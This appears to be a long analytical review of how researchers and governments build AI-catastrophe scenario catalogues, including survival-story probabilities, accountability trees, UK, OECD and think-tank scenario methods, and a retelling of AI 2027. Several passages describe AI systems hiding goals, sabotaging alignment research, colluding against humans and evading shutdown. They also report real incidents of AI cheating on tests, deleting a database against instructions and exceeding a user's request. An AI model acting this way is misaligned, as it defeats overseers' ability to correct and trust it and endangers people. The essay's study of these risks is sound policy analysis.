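|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

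For example, the alignment fan's result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence in particular stories. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined probability of 80 per cent must still expect alignment or oversight to succeed at least 75 per cent of the time to keep the risk at or below 5 per cent, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

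Two of their figures are wrong, though neither error affects the argument. They write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between the two chances of destruction. The chances of survival are 99.99 and 34.39 per cent, a ratio of about three. For someone who gives each story between 5 and 25 per cent, they put the lowest probability of doom at roughly 24 per cent. It should be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent.

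A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on how many stories are on the list. Someone who gives each of the four stories an even chance gets a 6.25 per cent chance that all of them fail. Merging the two plateau stories raises that to 12.5 per cent. Adding to the original four a fifth story, in which rival AI systems hold each other in check, lowers it to about 3 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not be exhaustive and suggest a category for "other survival stories", but they don't calculate its effect. They see no obvious reason why this category would rescue the strong optimist. That seems right, but the 5 per cent threshold is less secure.

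The layers can also fail together. An AI able to hide its goals during training could probably hide them from its overseers too, so anyone estimating how likely oversight is to work has to assume that alignment has already failed. The formula allows for this, but a reader who guesses the four probabilities separately may overlook it.

The stories also support conflicting policies. Cappelen and colleagues describe a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They infer that people who are relying on a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for one, and may have reason to prefer laws that punish harm afterwards to licences that prevent it. The argument depends largely on whether a disaster would lead to a ban, and they concede that this effect is hard to estimate.

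### Who is accountable?

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) wanted a classification that left nothing out. They adapted fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and divide its possible causes with a series of questions. The final categories cover every possibility as long as the answers at each branch do. Critch and Russell start from harm to society by AI and ask five yes-or-no questions.

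| Question | Category if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

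If every answer is yes, the harm belongs to a sixth category, state weaponisation. Short stories illustrate the categories. In a category 2 story, a company generates hate speech to test a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet. In a category 3 story, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about their friends, and over several years people come to distrust one another.

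Critch and Russell point out that a taxonomy can be exhaustive without being useful, as it would be if it sorted disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose to sort by accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and whom to regulate. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) applies a similar method to events that kill all or almost all humans. It first separates intended deaths from unintended ones, then divides the intended ones by whether the intention lay with a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself.

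### Loss of control, measured in dollars

Governments have begun to write "loss of control" into AI law without agreeing on what it means. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on AI risk to find out what researchers mean by the term. It selected passages that explained in detail how an AI could bring about some outcome and that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. The result was 40 scenarios, only 12 of which described the outcome concretely enough for the report to estimate its economic cost.

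They placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The graph has three regions:

- Deviation, for events below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a 2011 US national risk assessment. No scenario falls here.
- Bounded loss of control, for events that do great damage but that people could eventually contain. It holds eight scenarios, including pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.
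- Strict loss of control, for maximally severe and permanent events. It holds four, all of them human extinction.

The second axis, persistence, adds no information because Stix and colleagues could not estimate it separately and used the same dollar figure for both axes. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal line. Each score is 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), where D is the cost in dollars, so $1 scores 0, $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. Severity and persistence can differ, as in the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to erase about $1 trillion in market value. If that loss were counted as its cost, the crash would score 81 on both axes, yet prices recovered in less than half an hour. Stix and colleagues say that cost may not be a perfect measure and invite others to find a better one.

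No concrete scenario in the literature falls in the lowest region, which covers small incidents. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not cover such incidents, but the gap may exist because people who write about AI catastrophe have little reason to invent minor accidents. The three regions are a convenient way to talk about scale, and the researchers warn against treating the boundaries as exact.

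### End states

The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes 12 "aftermath scenarios", possible conditions of the world once people have built superintelligence or failed to. In some, humans live comfortably under a benevolent AI dictator, or keep a superintelligence as an "enslaved god". In others, an AI keeps a few humans as if in a zoo, or replaces humanity entirely. Some worlds have no superintelligence because a surveillance state bans it, society returns to older technology or humanity destroys itself first. Tegmark compares these worlds on questions such as whether humans still exist, are in control and are happy.

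This catalogue is little help in preventing a particular accident, but it reveals a disagreement that catalogues of causes can hide. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) starts from the position that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not inherently catastrophic, whereas other researchers define that loss of control as the catastrophe.

### Finding a place for gradual disempowerment

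A list, such as Clarke and Martin's, names cases without claiming to cover everything. A typology groups cases by some feature, but a case may belong to several groups or to none. For example, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is a typology that groups risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. A company that skimps on testing because of a race, and then loses control of its system, fits the last three. In a partition, every possible case falls into exactly one class. This matters for planning because only the probabilities of a partition have to add up to 100 per cent, and only a partition lets a planner claim to have left nothing out.

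One way to test a catalogue is to try to classify a scenario it was not built from. A good example is the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who could refuse an order. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, that need disappears, and any company or country that keeps humans in charge is at a competitive disadvantage.

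The process reinforces itself because companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence law and public opinion. Governments might tax AI companies and distribute the proceeds, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. No AI has to seize power, and each one may do exactly what its operators ask. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford food or land. They consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if living standards do not fall.

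In Critch and Russell's tree, this loss of influence fits under "diffusion of responsibility". Kulveit and colleagues say that one of the tree's risks matches theirs, and they quote the analysis of "Production Web". But the match depends on details that matter little to the people affected. If a single company supplied all the AI, the AI's creators would be a unified group, and the same loss of influence would fall under "worse than expected" or "wilful indifference" instead. The tree begins with harm to society, so someone who denies that rich but powerless people are harmed would leave out the relative version.

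Critch and Russell describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge in case their other categories miss something. It works as a hedge, and their tree comes close to placing every harm in exactly one category. But diffusion of responsibility is a very mixed category, since it includes both a market crash lasting minutes and a decline lasting decades.

The survival stories handle disempowerment worse. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful personal choice as doom, but not the loss of political control alone. By that definition, humanity survives relative disempowerment. The AI systems are powerful and have goals that keep them from destroying anyone, so the case counts as a success under the alignment story. Absolute disempowerment does count as doom, but the four stories give little guidance on how to avoid it. Overseers who searched for systems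 that aim to destroy humanity would find none, and developers who checked each system against its instructions would see nothing wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues say that readers may substitute their own definition of doom. But a stricter or looser definition changes every probability in the calculation and may require a new survival story, such as one in which laws keep people economically and politically necessary.

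Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their report because it is too uncertain. Their method would also have trouble with it. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy might grow quickly while people lose control of it, in which case an estimate of economic damage could show a gain.

None of this makes gradual disempowerment likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's account and a similar one for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted and neglecting how societies embed technology. This is a fair challenge to the claim that competition will force everyone to automate, since professions, courts and voters have often slowed profitable technologies. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that those institutions did so when they still depended on human work.

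### What the entries rest on

Most of the evidence behind these catalogues consists of thought experiments. "Production Web", for example, can show that many companies might each make a sensible decision and still cause a disaster together. It can also show that the argument depends on a failure to agree on when to slow down, but it cannot show that this failure is probable.

Historical analogies add some support when the same mechanism is at work. Kulveit and colleagues cite oil-funded states, which are less accountable to citizens whose taxes they do not need, and expect AI to create the same relationship on a larger scale. Other comparisons are looser. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 Chilean coup. The coup shows how fast a covert group can overthrow an established order, but its leaders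 already commanded an army. The paper also compares gradual loss of control to the flash crash, noting that automated trading had spread for years beforehand. The crash is a good example of hidden fragility, but people regained control almost at once.

Expert opinion determines which stories get attention and supplies most of the numbers, while there is less direct evidence. Stix and colleagues mention AI systems that cheat on tests, a coding AI that deleted a company's database after users told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. They classify the last two as deviations, well below the level of damage that would count as loss of control. Such incidents are evidence for the early steps of many stories, where a system acts against its instructions, but hardly for the later steps, where it gains lasting power.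 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that research can establish that a particular failure occurs without establishing any probability of extinction.

Critics can also object, with a good deal of truth, that vivid or familiar stories get onto the list first. Clarke and Martin chose prominent scenarios, but researchers surveyed at the time assigned only about half of the existential risk from AI to the three best-known ones. Chin chose six risks largely because other writers commonly discuss them, and describes each by seven features, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether one AI or several caused it. Taken at face value, these features allow 192 combinations. Stix and colleagues admit that their filter may favour extinction because its harm is unusually easy to calculate.

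Chin acknowledges that the six risks are not exhaustive and that the choice of features is subjective. Critch and Russell built their tree partly to find risks that familiar stories leave out, especially those that arise when many AI systems interact. Critch argues that the question of how AI could possibly kill everyone keeps coming up in policy debates, and that people who can imagine an answer may feel foolish giving it. A few concrete examples are enough to answer that question. Cappelen and colleagues argue that people who dismiss stories of destruction as speculative usually rely on an unstated story of survival, which may be just as speculative.

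These are good reasons to publish incomplete catalogues, but not to treat the number of entries under a heading as a measure of risk. For example, four of the 12 concrete loss-of-control scenarios end in extinction, but that does not mean a third of real losses of control would.

### Assumptions that have aged

Older catalogues often began with a single AI isolated in a laboratory until it escaped or somebody released it. AI companies have since connected their models to the internet, email and software tools, and sold access to millions of people. Sotala asked how an AI would get out, and the answer now is that companies release it for profit. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on where people deploy a system, what it can access and what they permit it to do.

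The idea that a superintelligence would arrive in a world otherwise like today's has become less plausible too. Less capable systems already write software and advise companies, so a much more capable one would probably face rivals and have many machines to exploit. Critch and Russell were already criticising the focus on a single misaligned system in 2023, since harm can also come from interactions between systems that each work as intended. A machine that destroys the world by taking a clumsy instruction literally is also harder to believe in now that language models usually interpret instructions as people intend. Clarke and Martin had already suggested that the greater danger is a system that understands human wishes but pursues something else.

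Other old assumptions have changed form. Recursive self-improvement now looks more like companies using AI throughout their research than like one program rewriting itself. A single dominant system also remains possible, since one company might pull ahead, as in Kokotajlo's story, and a million copies of one model might share the same hidden fault. Clarke and Martin mention similarity between systems as another variable but leave it out of their comparison. Similarity affects whether a world should be called "multipolar", because thousands of AI agents may have only three or four independent sets of goals among them.

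## How do governments and think tanks build a set of scenarios?

Governments and think tanks usually build scenarios from critical uncertainties, which are factors they judge both highly important and highly uncertain. They then decide which combinations to develop into stories. This guards against a weakness of the takeover literature, where vivid or familiar stories tend to get onto the list first. But people still have to choose the factors, rule out combinations and pick a few of the rest, and each step can leave out a future that somebody needed to plan for.

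The simplest method combines two critical uncertainties. For example, combining the pace of AI progress (fast or slow) with the number of leading developers (few or many) gives four scenarios. Readers can grasp all four quickly, but the writer has to infer what happens to safety, jobs and international relations from those two factors or imagine it. The UK government uses more factors and has published its method in enough detail to follow step by step.

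### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Officials prepared the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They started with five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each became an axis with a plausible but extreme outcome for 2030 at either end, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

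The officials compared the outcomes and threw out combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts took part in the work, according to the Government Office for Science.

The chosen scenarios include "AI Disappoints", where progress is slower than many expected and investors look elsewhere, and "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. Each finished scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis, so it can fall between the extremes used to build it. "AI 'Wild West'", for example, has a 3 for capability.

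### Ruling out combinations

Morphological analysis means listing every combination of values of several factors and discarding the inconsistent ones. Analysts save work by checking pairs of values, because a combination is inconsistent if any pair within it is. Six factors with five values each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs to check, and the saving grows with the number of values.

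The matrix below is an invented example with three factors, each of which has two possible values.

| | Low adoption | High adoption | Few jobs displaced | Many jobs displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Fast progress | Disputed | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Low adoption | – | – | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| High adoption | – | – | Consistent | Consistent |

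Suppose an analyst chooses three factors with two values each, such as AI progress (fast or slow), adoption (high or low) and jobs displaced (many or few). These have eight combinations. The analyst rejects the two that pair low adoption with many jobs displaced, because employers can hardly replace many workers with AI they don't use. If the analyst also believes that organisations always adopt highly capable AI, they will reject fast progress with low adoption, which leaves five combinations. But that last step removes a future in which hospitals, banks and courts refuse to rely on excellent AI, which a health ministry might have wanted to consider.

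Even the first rejection is debatable, since firms might stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. Rejecting a pair is a strong claim because it rules out the pair however the other factors turn out. With five two-valued axes, that removes 8 of the 32 combinations.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, reduced 25 candidate factors to nine and defined each as something that either happens or doesn't, which produces 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Its researchers then examined pairs and triplets of factors and discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, giving examples of what they ruled out.

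The Centre rejected one triplet as inconsistent because it combined no international agreement on AI safety, a developer a year ahead of all its competitors, and a leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions conflict if the front-runner is American, but all three can hold if a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone else. Rejecting the triplet therefore also excludes a future that American and European governments might want to think about.

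The Centre also rejected as unrealistic a scenario in which the United States and China enter an all-out AI race before AI can greatly accelerate AI research. The UK's 2026 set includes a scenario close to this, "Open Frontier", in which AI progress slows but the world largely splits into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips.

The Centre also left out a third set of futures, in which powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered these futures unlikely. Their absence from the catalogue is therefore no evidence that open-weight models are dangerous, though someone who had read only the finished stories could easily think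 it was.

### The 2026 edition

For its June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added labour displacement as a sixth. It had previously treated displacement as part of adoption, which confused how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. In the new scenarios, progress in capability slows (a score of 1), continues (3) or takes off (5).

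| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score means more of what is being scored, which is not always good. For example, a 5 for labour displacement means AI replaces large numbers of workers. The scale covers only what the office considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability describes AI well beyond that of 2026.

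In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and existing designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code and works about as well as a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks, but people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. A fall in the AI market holds back economic growth for a while. Cyberattacks are common, but defences generally keep up. Public opposition and legal liability discourage many organisations from giving AI much autonomy. Job losses mostly affect junior staff doing routine work.

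In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, after automated research speeds up its development. A partnership between the US government and leading American companies controls the most advanced systems, while the public gets versions about six months behind. During training, the leading system acquired a goal of resisting human control. It already runs critical systems, and it hides this goal well enough that each incident looks like an isolated fault. The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, but unemployment is above recession levels and only half of the workers replaced by AI find new jobs.

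### How much can five scenarios cover?

Six axes with two values each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. With five values each, they give 5⁶ = 15,625. The UK set describes five of these, or about 0.03 per cent.

This percentage makes the coverage look worse than it is. Many combinations are implausible, and many others are nearly the same, since a story with a 4 for adoption reads much like one with a 5. Planners mainly need to compare combinations of two factors, such as AI that is widely available and secure with AI that is widely available and insecure. Six two-valued axes form 15 pairs with four combinations each, or 60 in total.

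Six well-chosen scenarios can include all 60 pairs of factor settings. In one scenario, every factor is low. Across the other five, each factor is high in exactly three, and no two factors are high in the same three. For any two factors, the set then includes a scenario where both are low, one where both are high, and one where each is high while the other is low. The same design works for up to ten factors, so a short catalogue can be useful even when there are very many possible combinations. But the six scenarios would not include every combination of three or more factors, and some might not make sense as stories.

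If scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 4 and 5 as high, the UK's five scenarios include 34 of the 60 contrasts. Some of the missing ones are hard to believe, such as low adoption with high labour displacement. Others are easy to imagine, such as high capability with high security or high cooperation, or wide access with good security. An official who wants to know which problems would remain if extremely capable AI turned out to be safe will have to write a new scenario.

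A plan has a weakness if it fails in even one plausible scenario, however many other combinations exist. But it could work in all five scenarios and still fail in a sixth, so the missing scenarios matter most to someone who wants to claim that a policy is safe whatever happens.

### What does a vote select?

Voting keeps one author's favourites from dominating, and officials may be more willing to use scenarios that a large group of experts helped choose. But voting is an awkward way to get a diverse set, because diversity depends on how the scenarios differ from one another, and people usually vote for them one at a time.

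Suppose 70 experts each pick five scenarios from a shortlist with five about misuse and five about job losses. If the 40 experts who worry more about misuse pick those five, and the 30 who worry more about jobs pick the other five, the misuse scenarios win with 40 votes each. The catalogue then leaves out job losses, even though nobody wanted to exclude them. Such a vote also works against unfamiliar futures that only a few specialists take seriously, although finding these blind spots is one of the main reasons for writing scenarios.

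The 2023 selection avoided that extreme and included a scenario called "AI Disrupts the Workforce". But its two scenarios with the widest access to AI have safety scores of 1 and 2, while the three with the most restricted access have scores of 4 or 5. None of the five has a cooperation score above 3. A reader might conclude that restricting access to AI makes it safe, simply because the set contains no counterexample. The vote may not have caused this pattern, since the consistency checks or the writers could also have produced it. Experts could help prevent it by voting on whole sets, or by agreeing beforehand which contrasts the final five must contain. The 2026 edition does include a counterexample in Take-Off, where access is limited and security is at its worst.

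### Three other designs

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has a much simpler structure. Its four scenarios differ only in how fast AI improves: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The report describes each scenario with nine indicators of ability, such as language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 means human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

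Almost any rate of progress resembles one of these four paths, but they include little about who controls AI, whether it is safe or what happens to jobs. Each path also has two variants that allow for uneven progress, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI" for the path where progress otherwise continues.

The OECD paper also includes a stall in AI progress, which the UK set leaves out. Using information up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues consider it plausible that AI in 2030 will be roughly as capable as it was that month. AI has already advanced since then, so a stall would now begin from a higher level. Even in the UK's slowest scenarios, AI improves substantially from its 2026 level.

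The Centre for Future Generations wanted to explore more factors. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents its five scenarios, The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025) describes the two factors that organise them: whether AI progress is fast or levels off, and whether a few actors or many control development. According to the Centre's *The future of AI*, the researchers chose the scenarios to be varied and thought-provoking as well as plausible.

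They wrote each story year by year, and several stories shared an opening until some event separated them. The first draft of Arms Race assumed that rivalry between states would end in acute conflict. Outside experts who reviewed it thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so the Centre kept both endings. Later, the success of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek led the Centre to give Take-off an ending with many developers around the world.

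The Centre also published yearly estimates of how much computing power the largest AI training run would use. It assumed initial growth of 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and reduced both rates over time. It chose these rates to match the stories, so the graphs make the stories easier to compare but are not independent evidence for them.

In a 2025 report, RAND describes eight scenarios for how AGI might affect geopolitics in the long run. The scenarios differ in whether AGI development is centralised or decentralised, and in whether the outcome favours the United States. American officials can see at once which futures to aim for. But a scenario with a fixed outcome is less useful for testing a policy, since the test is supposed to find out whether the policy leads to a good result. Planners in other countries would also have to decide for themselves which outcomes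 are favourable. The Government Office for Science instead asks its readers which scenario would be best for their own objectives.

The table compares the three catalogues that have a fixed end date.

| | UK, 2026 | OECD | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | Six critical uncertainties | Pace of progress, described by nine abilities | Pace of progress and concentration of development |
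| Scenarios | Five | Four, with eight variants | Five, with ten endings |
| Horizon | 2030, with brief outlooks to 2040 | 2030 | 2032 |
| People consulted | Thirteen government bodies and 16 named outside experts, including staff of Google DeepMind and IBM | National delegations and outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio | Twenty experts, with no direct ties to industry |
| Likelihoods | None; outside the project's scope | None; too uncertain | None; the Centre wanted readers to consider every path |

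The Centre excluded people from AI companies to keep commercial interests out of its work. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out some of the people who know most about unreleased systems. The UK included people from AI companies, accepting the risk of commercial influence in order to draw on their knowledge.

The choice of factors also reflects what each organisation cares about. The Centre wanted its factors to be as independent of one another as possible, so it left job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, off its final list. The UK government, which has to pay unemployment benefits, made job losses a separate axis.

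### Assumptions that shape the UK scenarios

The UK scenarios assume that the UK government takes no action, so that policies can be tested against them. In 2023, the office left out every largely favourable future because most of the experts it consulted thought that managing the risks would require government action. The office also thought it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The scenarios are therefore bleaker than the futures it expects, and anyone who reads them as forecasts will expect too much harm.

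The rule is hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners agree on international safety standards. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so this scenario seems to include a British policy decision. A department testing whether Britain should join such an agreement would first have to remove that decision from the scenario.

The office also assumes that adoption rises with capability, because more capable AI is more reliable, which gives people more uses for it and more reason to trust it. In the 2026 set, adoption scores 1 or 3 in scenarios where progress slows and 4 or 5 in the rest. The office concedes that adoption could be low despite high capability if access is restricted or if laws, organisations and culture hinder it, and that AI would then displace fewer workers. In the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI was such a case, scoring 5 for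 capability and only 2 for use. The assumption is also in tension with the office's own advice that the axes of a scenario set should be independent.

The treatment of misalignment is more troubling. The only scenario with a capability score of 5 is the one in which the most advanced AI secretly resists human control. That scenario also has an arms race and neglected safety work, so a reader can't tell how much of the danger comes from speed. Both scenarios in which progress simply continues have security scores of 4 or 5. An official who expects steady progress and concentrates on those two will find AI that mostly does what its operators intend, even though several of the best-known takeover stories involve gradual progress. Open Frontier does include rogue systems that gather resources and evade shutdown, but AI progress has slowed in that scenario.

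A second take-off scenario with good security, or a version of Transformation Economy with hidden misalignment, would help separate the two factors. The office has already written such a pair at the slow end, where Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2.

The security score also combines whether AI does what its developers intend, whether people can control and understand it, and whether criminals or hostile states misuse it. In Transformation Economy, AI systems generally behave well, but misuse still causes serious incidents. Better training might fix a misaligned system but would do little to stop a criminal from misusing a well-behaved one, so a department should read the text that explains the score before it plans a response.

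The Government Office for Science also acknowledges that its six uncertainties include little that directly concerns social effects such as loneliness and job quality, and that shortages of energy and computing power could hold AI back in many futures. The Centre for Future Generations left out most effects on particular sectors and acknowledges that its expert group may have missed some viewpoints, partly because several people lacked the time to take part fully. Its project took eight months, long enough for the scenarios to go out of date during the writing.

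### Shared experts

When several catalogues describe similar futures, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people had worked on each one. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised on the UK's 2026 scenarios and contributed to those of the Centre for Future Generations. His OECD co-author, Dexter Docherty, also contributed to the Centre's scenarios, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge advised both the Centre and the UK.

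Some of the text also overlaps. In the fastest scenarios from both the OECD and the UK, robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments" in many industries, though the OECD adds that robots not built for a particular role still largely lag behind humans in it. The Centre says its choice of morphological analysis seemed better justified once the UK had published scenarios made the same way. Sharing people and methods is normal in a small field and probably improves each catalogue. It also means that three catalogues with a similar take-off scenario are much weaker evidence that such a take-off is plausible than three independent judgements would be.

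## What does one detailed storyline or a role-playing game add?

Most catalogue entries mainly describe the world at a chosen date. A detailed storyline also has to put events in order and explain the decisions that lead from one to the next. A role-playing game gives those decisions to several people with conflicting aims, so no single author controls what happens. Both can reveal problems that a grid of factors hides, but not how likely those problems are.

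### The story of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to do AI research. Each system helps build the next. The table gives their estimates of how much faster algorithms improve with each system's help than with human researchers alone.

| Date in the story | System | Pace of algorithmic progress | Events |
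|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Speeds up coding; by mid-2026 China starts to pool its companies' AI research |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | China steals a copy in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Codes better than any human; 200,000 copies run at once |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Surpasses every human at AI research; 300,000 copies run at once |

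OpenBrain's training leaves Agent-4 misaligned. It rewards success at difficult tasks, but outside a few areas it can't distinguish honest answers from ones that merely look honest. Agent-4 comes to value success and treat its rules as a nuisance. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself, and secretly does poor work on research that might expose it. OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious when Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage.

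In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their warning to the *New York Times*. The US government joins the company's leaders on an oversight committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. China's leading company is only two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-5 wins officials' trust by being extremely useful, then persuades the military that it needs new weapons and robots to keep up with China. China's AI is misaligned too, with somewhat different goals, and the two systems secretly agree to help each other against humanity. They arrange a peace deal in which a single successor replaces them both. In mid-2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

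This ending nearly matches the one combination missing from Clarke and Martin's takeover stories, although progress in *AI 2027* is extremely rapid rather than sudden.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, brings in outside researchers and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a less capable system that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning, and what they learn from it helps them align its successors. Meanwhile, the president makes rival American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

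In the AI Futures Project's summary of this ending, the American superintelligence resolves the rivalry with China by offering resources in deep space to China's misaligned AI in return for its cooperation. A small committee of executives and officials controls humanity's future and happens to use its power mostly well. Even the hopeful ending therefore depends on a few people using their power well when nobody can force them to.

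### Writing one period at a time

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and wrote the story up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and began again. They extrapolated trends to estimate quantities such as computing power, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

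This process produced the race ending. The AI Futures Project added the slowdown ending because it also wanted a more hopeful one that started from roughly the same premises. In a footnote, it says the slowdown ending was harder to write because the writers were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult position. The matching 6–4 votes therefore don't mean that the two endings are equally likely.

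The story also depends on OpenBrain catching Agent-4 before the vote. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that OpenBrain never would, in which case there would be no leaked warning and probably no vote.

### Why 2027, if the authors expected it later?

Most scenario writers insist that they aren't predicting anything, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that their goal is predictive accuracy. Readers can therefore score much of *AI 2027* as a forecast by comparing it with events. When it was published, 2027 was roughly the year they thought most likely for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of having arrived, were later.

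The most likely year can come before the median when the probabilities peak in the near future and have a long tail of later dates. The figures below are invented.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| 2031–35 | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

No single year is more likely for AGI than 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2029. A person with these beliefs could honestly write a story set in 2027 while giving a 72 per cent chance that AGI will come later or not at all.

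The team also chose the year partly for convenience. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the earlier date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

Writing a story period by period can also make it move too fast, because choosing the most likely next step each time leaves out delays that add up. Suppose each of three steps has a 50 per cent chance of taking one year, a 30 per cent chance of taking two and a 20 per cent chance of taking three. A writer who always picks the most likely length gets a total of three years. But if the steps are independent, the chance of that total is only 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, and the most likely total is five years, at 28.5 per cent.

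### The dispute over the timeline model

AI 2027 supported its date with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons. In its most heavily criticised variant, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, n doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so even an infinite number of doublings would take 50 months.

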